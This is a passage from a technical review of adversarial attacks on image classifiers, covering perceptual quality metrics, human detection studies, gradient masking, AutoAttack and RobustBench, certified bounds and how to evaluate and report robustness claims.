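On undefended networks, PGD-Imp probably loses very little by ignoring all this. Zhao and colleagues report an iterated sign attack with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about one grey level and a total colour difference of 256. If that total is the square root of the summed squares over 299 by 299 pixels, the image size that fits the published norms, the typical difference is about 0.86 per pixel, which is below the visibility threshold of 1. PGD-Imp also changes values by one level, but only about a third of them, so its typical colour difference should be even smaller.

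A perceptual constraint is more useful when the attacker needs a larger change. Zhao and colleagues report that their colour-based attacks are more robust and transfer better than conventional norm-based ones. If an attack stops just past the decision boundary, the resulting image is unlikely to be robust or to transfer well.

### What the quality scores measure

Li and colleagues support their claim with four image-quality measures. These are the scores for the untargeted attacks on ResNet-50:

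| Attack | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 41.91 dB | 0.9872 | 0.0061 | 5.57 |
| PerC-AL | 46.35 dB | 0.9894 | 0.0029 | 8.62 |
| SSAH | 43.73 dB | 0.9911 | 0.0021 | 4.48 |
| PGD-Imp | 52.93 dB | 0.9988 | 0.0003 | 1.12 |

PSNR adds almost no information to the $\ell_2$ norm, because it depends only on that norm and the number of values. For 150,528 values and PGD-Imp's average norm of 0.89, it is 52.8 dB, close to the reported 52.93. The same calculation gives 43.3 dB for SSAH, 45.5 for PerC-AL and 41.8 for AdvDrop. All four reported values are slightly higher, as expected if PSNR is averaged over images instead of computed from the average norm. PGD-Imp's 9.2 dB lead over SSAH is therefore its threefold lead in $\ell_2$ expressed on a logarithmic scale, so the PSNR and $\ell_2$ columns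 are not independent evidence.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images and averages the results. In its usual form, the score for one window is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

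If the perturbation is noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_\delta$, unrelated to the picture, the formula reduces to

$$1-\text{SSIM} = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\delta^2+C_2}.$$

The usual $C_2$ is about 58.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 255. With this value, noise of 0.58 grey levels lowers SSIM by about 0.006 in a blank patch of sky, but only by 0.0004 in a textured patch with a standard deviation of 20 levels. Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on where the noise is. But the drop in SSIM still grows with the square of the noise, so SSIM also partly repeats what the norm measures. SSAH's squared norm is 8.9 times PGD-Imp's, and the gap between its SSIM and 1 is 7.4 times as large.

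SSIM can also be a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. Sharif and colleagues found that pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77.

The other two measures rely on neural networks. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is the distance between the features a network computes for the two images. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images, using the mean and covariance of their features in an Inception network. A low FID shows that the altered images resemble the originals as a group, but a few conspicuous failures among 1,000 images might hardly affect the FID.

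SSIM, LPIPS and FID contain some information that the $\ell_2$ norm lacks, since all three rank SSAH ahead of PerC-AL even though SSAH has the larger norm. PGD-Imp comes first on every measure. However, the comparison omits colour difference, which PerC-AL was designed to keep small.

Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor a feature distance simpler than LPIPS matched their participants' judgements. For the macaw image, the median feature distance at which people noticed a change was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD's noise, so feature distance overstated how visible the adversarial noise was. If LPIPS has the same bias, PGD-Imp's changes are slightly less visible than its low score indicates.

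All of this evidence comes from formulas. Li and colleagues also published enlarged sections of an attacked image and saw almost no noise pattern in the PGD-Imp version, but they did not test the images on other viewers.

### What people notice

The most relevant human study also used images of 224 by 224 pixels. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images of birds: ten photographs, each in its original form and with adversarial perturbations of up to one, two, four and eight grey levels. Participants said whether each image had been altered.

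Participants detected more than 80% of the perturbations at eight levels and a majority at four. They did poorly at the lowest levels, and Redgrave and Czajka conclude that people almost always miss minimal perturbations. These results agree with those of Sen and colleagues, who added noise from a single sign step to a photograph of a panda. Their median participant noticed the noise when the average change was about four levels per value.

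PGD-Imp's untargeted perturbations stay within one level and leave most values unchanged, so most people would probably miss them too. The evidence is indirect, though, because Redgrave and Czajka didn't test PGD-Imp.

Four of every five images in Redgrave and Czajka's survey were perturbed, so someone who always answered "altered" would have detected every perturbation. The detection rates mean little without knowing how often people wrongly called the originals altered, which Redgrave and Czajka also plot.

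*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a design that deals with this problem. Its 50 participants saw pairs of images in all four combinations of clean and perturbed, so someone who always gave the same answer would be right only 50% of the time. The perturbations targeted sites in the brain's visual system, so the detection rates would not establish whether people can see the changes PGD-Imp makes.

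Small studies can easily make an attack look invisible. *SSTA* (2023) had just over 20 people compare altered images side by side with the originals, for 100 seconds each, and reports that they generally judged its images to be the same as the originals. This allows close inspection, but a tendency to answer "the same" doesn't show that people couldn't tell the images apart.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCOOTER* why an ordinary significance test can't show that an attack is invisible. The test checks for a difference between two sets of ratings. If it finds no significant difference, the images may look alike, or the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. To show that the attack is invisible, researchers have to set a tolerance in advance and show that the true difference lies within it.

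Suppose viewers rate images from $-2$ (definitely modified) to $+2$ (definitely real), and the tolerance is 0.2. If original images score 0.1 higher on average, with a margin of error of 0.3, the true difference could be anywhere from $-0.2$ to 0.4. This difference is not statistically significant, but it could exceed the tolerance, so the study hasn't shown that the change is invisible. With a margin of 0.05, the whole range would lie within the tolerance, and the ratings would count as equivalent.

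The same objection applies to Sharif and colleagues' conclusion that an $\ell_2$ norm of 6 is a reasonable limit. They based it on people's 89% accuracy on the altered images, which was not significantly below the 93% for unaltered images. A person can also label a picture correctly while plainly seeing the noise on it.

### Undefended and robust networks

The minimum size of an adversarial perturbation depends heavily on the network. Redgrave and Czajka trained networks on the bird photographs and attacked them with AutoAttack. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks at each $\ell_\infty$ budget, measured in grey levels.

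| Training | Unaltered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 34.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |

The undefended network fails on nearly every image at one grey level, a change that people usually miss. The claim that the smallest perturbation doesn't need to be hidden seems to hold for this network, but it doesn't hold equally for every undefended network. An ordinary ResNet-18 still labelled 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at one level and 6% at two, perhaps because these images are much smaller, so an attack has fewer values to change and must change each of them more.

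By contrast, of the images that the adversarially trained network labels correctly when unaltered, 80% survive a budget of one level and 39% survive four. For those 39%, AutoAttack found no successful perturbation within the range where most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants started to notice changes.

A larger successful perturbation on such an image may be visible, but you can't tell from its $\ell_\infty$ norm. Sen and colleagues' median participant missed changes of up to about 30 levels when only 96 scattered pixels of the panda were changed. People are much more likely to notice changes of that size across the whole image. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably.

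Attackers could try to disguise the larger change instead, and Fazlija and colleagues tested how well this works. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained to withstand perturbations of four grey levels, using three attacks that alter colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images on the scale from $-2$ to $+2$. Participants first had to pass tests for colour blindness and comprehension, and they didn't see the originals beside the altered versions.

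None of the six attacks met the standard for invisibility, a difference of at most 0.2 points between the average ratings of real and altered images. In the first experiment, the real photographs averaged only 0.92 out of a possible 2, so participants often doubted them too.

Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheap first check. It consistently flagged images from four of the six attacks but missed problems that people noticed in the other two. The study doesn't cover PerC-AL, AdvDrop or SSAH, whose changes are subtler than recolouring part of a picture, so it can't show whether their changes would stay invisible to people when the target is a robust network.

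## What the attacks show about a classifier's robustness

Whether an attacker can hide a change to an image depends on how close the nearest misclassified image is, and that distance is usually impractical to compute for a deep network. An attack finds some misclassified image, but a closer one may exist. This matters little for showing that a classifier is weak, but a great deal for showing that it is robust, because the evidence of robustness consists of images for which the attack found no misclassified version.

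### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Let $r_i^\star$ be the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err on image $i$, and let $d_i$ be the smallest that an attack has found. Both are zero if the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong, and $d_i$ is infinite if the attack found no error. Since $d_i$ can never be smaller than $r_i^\star$, the measured robust accuracy $R$ on $n$ images can never be lower than the true value $R^\star$:

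$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{i : d_i > \varepsilon\}}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{\#\{i : r_i^\star > \varepsilon\}}{n} = R^\star(\varepsilon).$$

If two attacks give different values on the same images, the lower one is closer to the true value, though it may still be too high.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give an example of an attack that missed errors. They attacked a vision transformer on ImageNet with the $\ell_1$ version of Auto-PGD, which succeeded on 63.50% of the images. They then added a second limit, that no single value could change by more than four grey levels. This changed the path of the search, and the success rate rose to 67.25%. Every perturbation that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first one alone, so the original run must have missed errors on at least 3.75% of the images.

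PGD-Imp's success on all 1,000 images is strong evidence that the undefended ResNet-50 is weak, because a better attack could only make the network look weaker.

### One run, a whole curve

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and the robustness curve shows the share of images whose distance exceeds each perturbation budget. Suppose the distances for five images are 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.6 and infinity. The classifier gets the first image wrong even when it is unperturbed, so the curve starts at 80%. It drops to 60% at a budget of 0.7, to 40% at 1.4 and to 20% at 2.6, where it stays. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend computing the curve this way, by sorting the images by distance and sweeping a threshold across them.

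PGD that stops on success falls between fixed-budget and minimal-perturbation attacks. It gives the norm of each successful perturbation, so a single run with a budget of eight grey levels also gives an estimate of the classifier's robustness at every smaller budget. The estimate is coarse because the first misclassified point on the attack's path may not be the closest one to the original image, but a run without stopping gives almost no information about smaller budgets.

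The result for the last image in the example is suspect. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can always turn one picture into a picture of a different class, so an error must exist at some distance. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, and treating a curve that levels off above zero as a sign of a problem with the attack.

### Early stopping and step sizes affect different numbers

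Robust accuracy at a fixed budget depends only on whether the attack finds an error within that budget for each image. Once it does, the image counts as broken regardless of later steps. Stopping on success therefore gives the same robust accuracy as a full run that records any success, and only the reported norms and running time differ.

Many PGD attacks that run all their steps don't save the adversarial images they find along the way. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if the classifier labelled it correctly and had mislabelled an earlier one. When they repeated the original evaluation of a defence based on random image transformations, the attack had discarded a success on 33% of the images, which stopping at the first success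 would have prevented.

The equivalence assumes that the classifier always gives the same output for the same image. If it is randomised, an image just past the decision boundary may fool it on one run and not on the next. Croce and Hein tested three versions of a randomised classifier at a budget of eight grey levels. The boundary-following attack FAB left robust accuracy at 63–66%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 7–12%. They explain that FAB's images lie so close to the boundary that a small variation in the classifier makes them fail. Early-stopped PGD images have the same weakness.

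Step sizes matter on the images where the attack hasn't succeeded. One defence trains several networks to disagree with each other. Its original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 48%. When Pintor and colleagues used 100 steps, the robust accuracy fell to 0%. PGD-Imp could also overestimate the accuracy of a robust network, since its steps add up to exactly the budget and leave much of the ball unexplored.

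Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. This check is less informative than usual for PGD-Imp, because doubling $T$ also makes every step smaller and leaves the total movement unchanged. Detecting a cycle doesn't rule out an error either, since PGD can start to cycle after missing one.

### Gradient masking

Some defences make a classifier look robust by spoiling the gradients that attacks rely on, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient can't find them.

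A classifier's gradient can vanish by accident. Suppose there are two classes and the true class leads by 2 logits. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is about 0.12. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves all the predictions the same, but the lead grows to 200 logits and the probability of the wrong class falls to about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The gradient is then also zero, and a sign step leaves the input unchanged.

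Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients, and the same PGD attack then gave a far more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

A noisy loss has a similar effect. On a network by Xiao and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with a targeted loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. When gradient-based attacks do much worse than a black-box one, the gradients are probably misleading.

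This warning sign can also appear without deliberate tricks. Square Attack did better than both versions of Auto-PGD on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, and tied with one version on the ninth. The eight included Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, where the difference was two points.

### Telling a failed attack from a strong defence

Several of the checks that Carlini and colleagues propose test for properties that any working attack must have. Taking many steps should work better than taking one. A larger budget should never lower the success rate. Attacks that use gradients should beat random search on individual images as well as on average, because even a few images on which random search succeeds and PGD fails can reveal a problem with the attack.

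Some robustness claims are impossible for any defence. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so at that budget no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median $\ell_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so a claim of median robustness beyond that distance must be wrong.

The most important recommendation is that the attack be adaptive, meaning that someone has studied the defence and designed the attack to defeat it. This is harder to reduce to a test. Carlini and colleagues warn that standard attacks with default settings are tuned to older defences and may not work on a new one. They also say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

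Pintor and colleagues turned part of this advice into six automatic tests:

| Problem | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty component with a simple approximation when computing gradients |
| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over many random draws |
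| Discarded success | An earlier image fooled the classifier but the last one doesn't | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or longer steps |
| Part of the defence ignored | The image fools a substitute network but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Search stuck | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

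A failed PGD-Imp run would probably trigger the fourth test almost every time. Its steps grow throughout the run, and the last ten of 100 steps make up 19% of the total movement, so the loss will usually still be rising at the end.

Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed or questionable, using 100 images for each. The table shows robust accuracy under the original attack, under Auto-PGD with each of two losses, and after they fixed the problems the tests revealed.

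| Defence | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

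Automatic step sizes fix only some of these evaluations. Taking the better of the two Auto-PGD results brings four defences to 3% or less. The other three involve noisy gradients or a component with no gradient, which no step-size rule can fix. The right loss also depends on the defence, since DLR is needed for defensive distillation and cross-entropy for the detector.

Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six newer defences, five of them from the public ranking RobustBench. The "search stuck" test gave a warning for all six, and they conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The warning seems justified for one of the six, a defence by Stutz and colleagues. Auto-PGD left its robust accuracy at 90%, but the test gave a warning on all ten images they tried. Scionis and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on a network, perhaps the same one, from a team with the same lead author, and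 it reduced the network's accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

The conclusion is less convincing for the other five, where the test failed on two to five images out of ten. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image hasn't necessarily missed an adversarial example within eight grey levels of it. When Scionis and colleagues ran much longer searches on 30 networks, they never lowered AutoAttack's $\ell_\infty$ result by more than half a point. But Pintor and colleagues point out that a stronger attack may still succeed even when none of the tests gives a warning.

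### What certified bounds add

Failed attacks cannot prove that an image is safe at a given budget, no matter how many are tried. A certificate can prove this because it is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain norm changes the classifier's answer.

One way to get a certificate is to bound how fast the margin can fall. In the two-value example with a curved boundary, the margin was $10 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2 - \delta_1^2$. Within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.41, its gradient is never longer than $\sqrt{5.82^2 + 4^2} \approx 7.06$, so the margin can fall by at most $1.41 \times 7.06 \approx 9.96$, which is less than the 10 needed for an error. The classifier is therefore safe up to 1.41, while the attack FMN found an error at 1.701 after seven steps. The true distance to the nearest error is 1.697, so nearly all of the gap between the two figures comes from the certificate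 being too low.

The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that the share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a verifier can fail to certify a robust image. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound.

The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks can be very close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for certification. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, its certified accuracy is 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so only 0.64% of the digits are neither certified nor successfully attacked. The paper that introduced the network had reported 96.38% from the attack used there, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

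Such a narrow gap is unusual. Exact verification of a network built from ReLUs, the most common kind of artificial neuron, is NP-complete, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, so researchers mostly use faster methods that give weaker guarantees. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes interval bound propagation, which needs the least computation and tracks the range of values each part of the network can take. Another approach, randomised smoothing, gives a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports $\ell_2$ bounds much closer to PGD's results than earlier ones, but the bounds from any method of this type become loose once the perturbations are large enough.

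Certificates also cover only the images that someone has checked, so, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a proof about one set of test images guarantees nothing about any other image.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For most networks an evaluator has to rely on attacks, and different attacks fail on different networks. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, deals with this by combining four of them without any settings to tune:

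- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps against each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, also against nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks fools the classifier. On one CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang, the best single attack left 31.19% of images correctly classified, and the four together left 29.35%.

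Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks and was never more than 12 points worse than the best one. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points worse than the best attack on one network.

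The number of queries per image depends on how robust the classifier is. An image that withstands all four attacks takes about 9,700 queries: 200 for the first attack, 1,800 for the second, roughly 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack. If the first attack succeeds, the image takes at most 200. This estimate fits the measurements of Scionis and colleagues, who counted an average of 6,691 queries per image on a network with a robust accuracy of 67.8% and 192 on one with a robust accuracy of 0%.

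*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public ranking based on AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, the standard budgets are eight grey levels in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. A common test makes results comparable and removes the temptation to choose a weak attack, although it can't replace an adaptive attack. The site now flags an evaluation as possibly flawed when Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the ranking for listing only robust networks, which hides how much ordinary accuracy each defence loses.

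### From one budget to the whole curve

A ranking at a single budget can also mislead, because it may reverse at another budget. Suppose that every image has a distance of 1 on network A, while on network B half of the images have a distance of 0.4 and half a distance of 2. A keeps 100% of its accuracy at a budget of 0.5 and none at 1.5, while B keeps 50% at both.

*Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, replaces the single budget with curves from ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, including the version of Auto-PGD with a moving radius. They tested 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. Ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image scored almost the same on both groups, so the choice doesn't seem overfitted to the first 17 networks.

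The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The averages for AutoAttack are arithmetic from the published scores.

| | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average optimality, ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on optimality | 13 | 12 | 10 |
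| Networks where it does so on robust accuracy at the standard budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average change in robust accuracy at that budget, in points | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

The $\ell_2$ results matter most because they show that AutoAttack had overestimated robustness. On one ImageNet network at the standard budget, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Both figures are upper bounds, so AutoAttack's was at least 4.8 points too high on those images.

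For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, AutoAttack remains the better choice at a single perturbation budget. The ensemble was weaker on eight of the 13 networks, by between one and nine images in 1,000, even though it used 12,000 queries per image and AutoAttack averaged at most 6,691. The extra queries are reasonable when the goal is the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

### How much the rankings change

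Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by AutoAttack's results at ten different budgets. In $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. In $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of this movement may mean little, since a few images can change the order when the networks' robust accuracies are close, as they are when most are near zero.

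Some reversals are large, however. At the standard $\ell_2$ budget, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues still classifies 71.1% of images correctly under attack, compared with 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues. The second network does better at larger budgets and slightly better over the whole curve.

Scionis and colleagues rank networks without choosing a budget by dividing the area under each network's curve by the area for a hypothetical best defence. For each image, this defence has the largest distance found on any network. In the example with networks A and B, the average distances are 1 and 1.2, and the best defence averages 1.5, so A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.80.

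Although this score doesn't require picking one budget, it still involves a judgement about which budgets matter. It weights every budget equally up to the point where the best defence fails, including budgets at which the change may be obvious to a person. Someone who cares only about small perturbations should prefer network A, despite its lower score.

The choice of norm changes how networks rank even more. The CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues ranks first in $\ell_\infty$ but 16th of 20 in $\ell_2$. Under attack at the standard $\ell_1$ budget, it classifies 7.8% of images correctly, compared with about 67% in $\ell_\infty$. Perturbations with the same $\ell_1$ norm can also differ, consisting of a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian and colleagues found that $\ell_1$ attacks on undefended networks usually kept at least 95% of their success when no value could change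 by more than 32 grey levels.

*Adversarial Frontiers* has limits that affect how far to trust its comparison:

- **The scores are relative.** An ensemble's optimality depends on which attacks are in the pool, and a defence's score depends on which networks are in the study.
- **Every attack in the pool uses gradients.** On a network like that of Xiao and colleagues, all of them could fail together. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack.
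- **AutoAttack's curve is partly a guess.** Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and drew straight lines between the results. Where a true curve sags below such a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. A small error of this kind could matter in $\ell_\infty$, where the average scores differ by only 0.3 points.

Scionis and colleagues suggest that evaluators can save queries by rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries could only lower the new defence's curve further. The comparison is sound for the two measurements, but the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new one's. Only a certified lower bound for the established defence would rule that out. In their example, the two curves are about 30 points apart at eight grey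 levels, so a reversal is unlikely.

### What to run and what to report

How much work an evaluation needs depends on the claim. One successful attack within the stated budget is enough to show that a classifier is weak, and PGD with small steps and early stopping can find one with little compute. The evaluator should save each image in the format that the classifier will receive and test it again.

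A claim of robustness needs much more:

1. State the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.
2. Run AutoAttack at the standard budget, then a minimum-norm attack or ensemble for the curve. Repeat the main attack from about ten random starts and keep the closest error for each image. A bad start then costs only computation.
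3. Add an attack designed for the specific defence. For a randomised classifier, average the gradients over several draws and check each success more than once.
4. Double the number of steps, remove the budget limit and try an attack without gradients. If any of these gives a surprising result, repair the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.
5. Combine all the attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every one of them failed. Report a certified lower bound beside the result if the network allows it.

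The report should give the accuracy on unaltered images, the whole curve, the settings of each attack and the number of queries it used, and the number of test images. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 100. An error of 5 points is larger than many of the differences between published defences.

Publishing the distance for every image is more useful than publishing only the percentages, because the next person to attack the same network can take the smaller of the old and new distances for each image, as Cinà and colleagues do in AttackBench. They can then lower the robustness estimate without repeating the earlier work.
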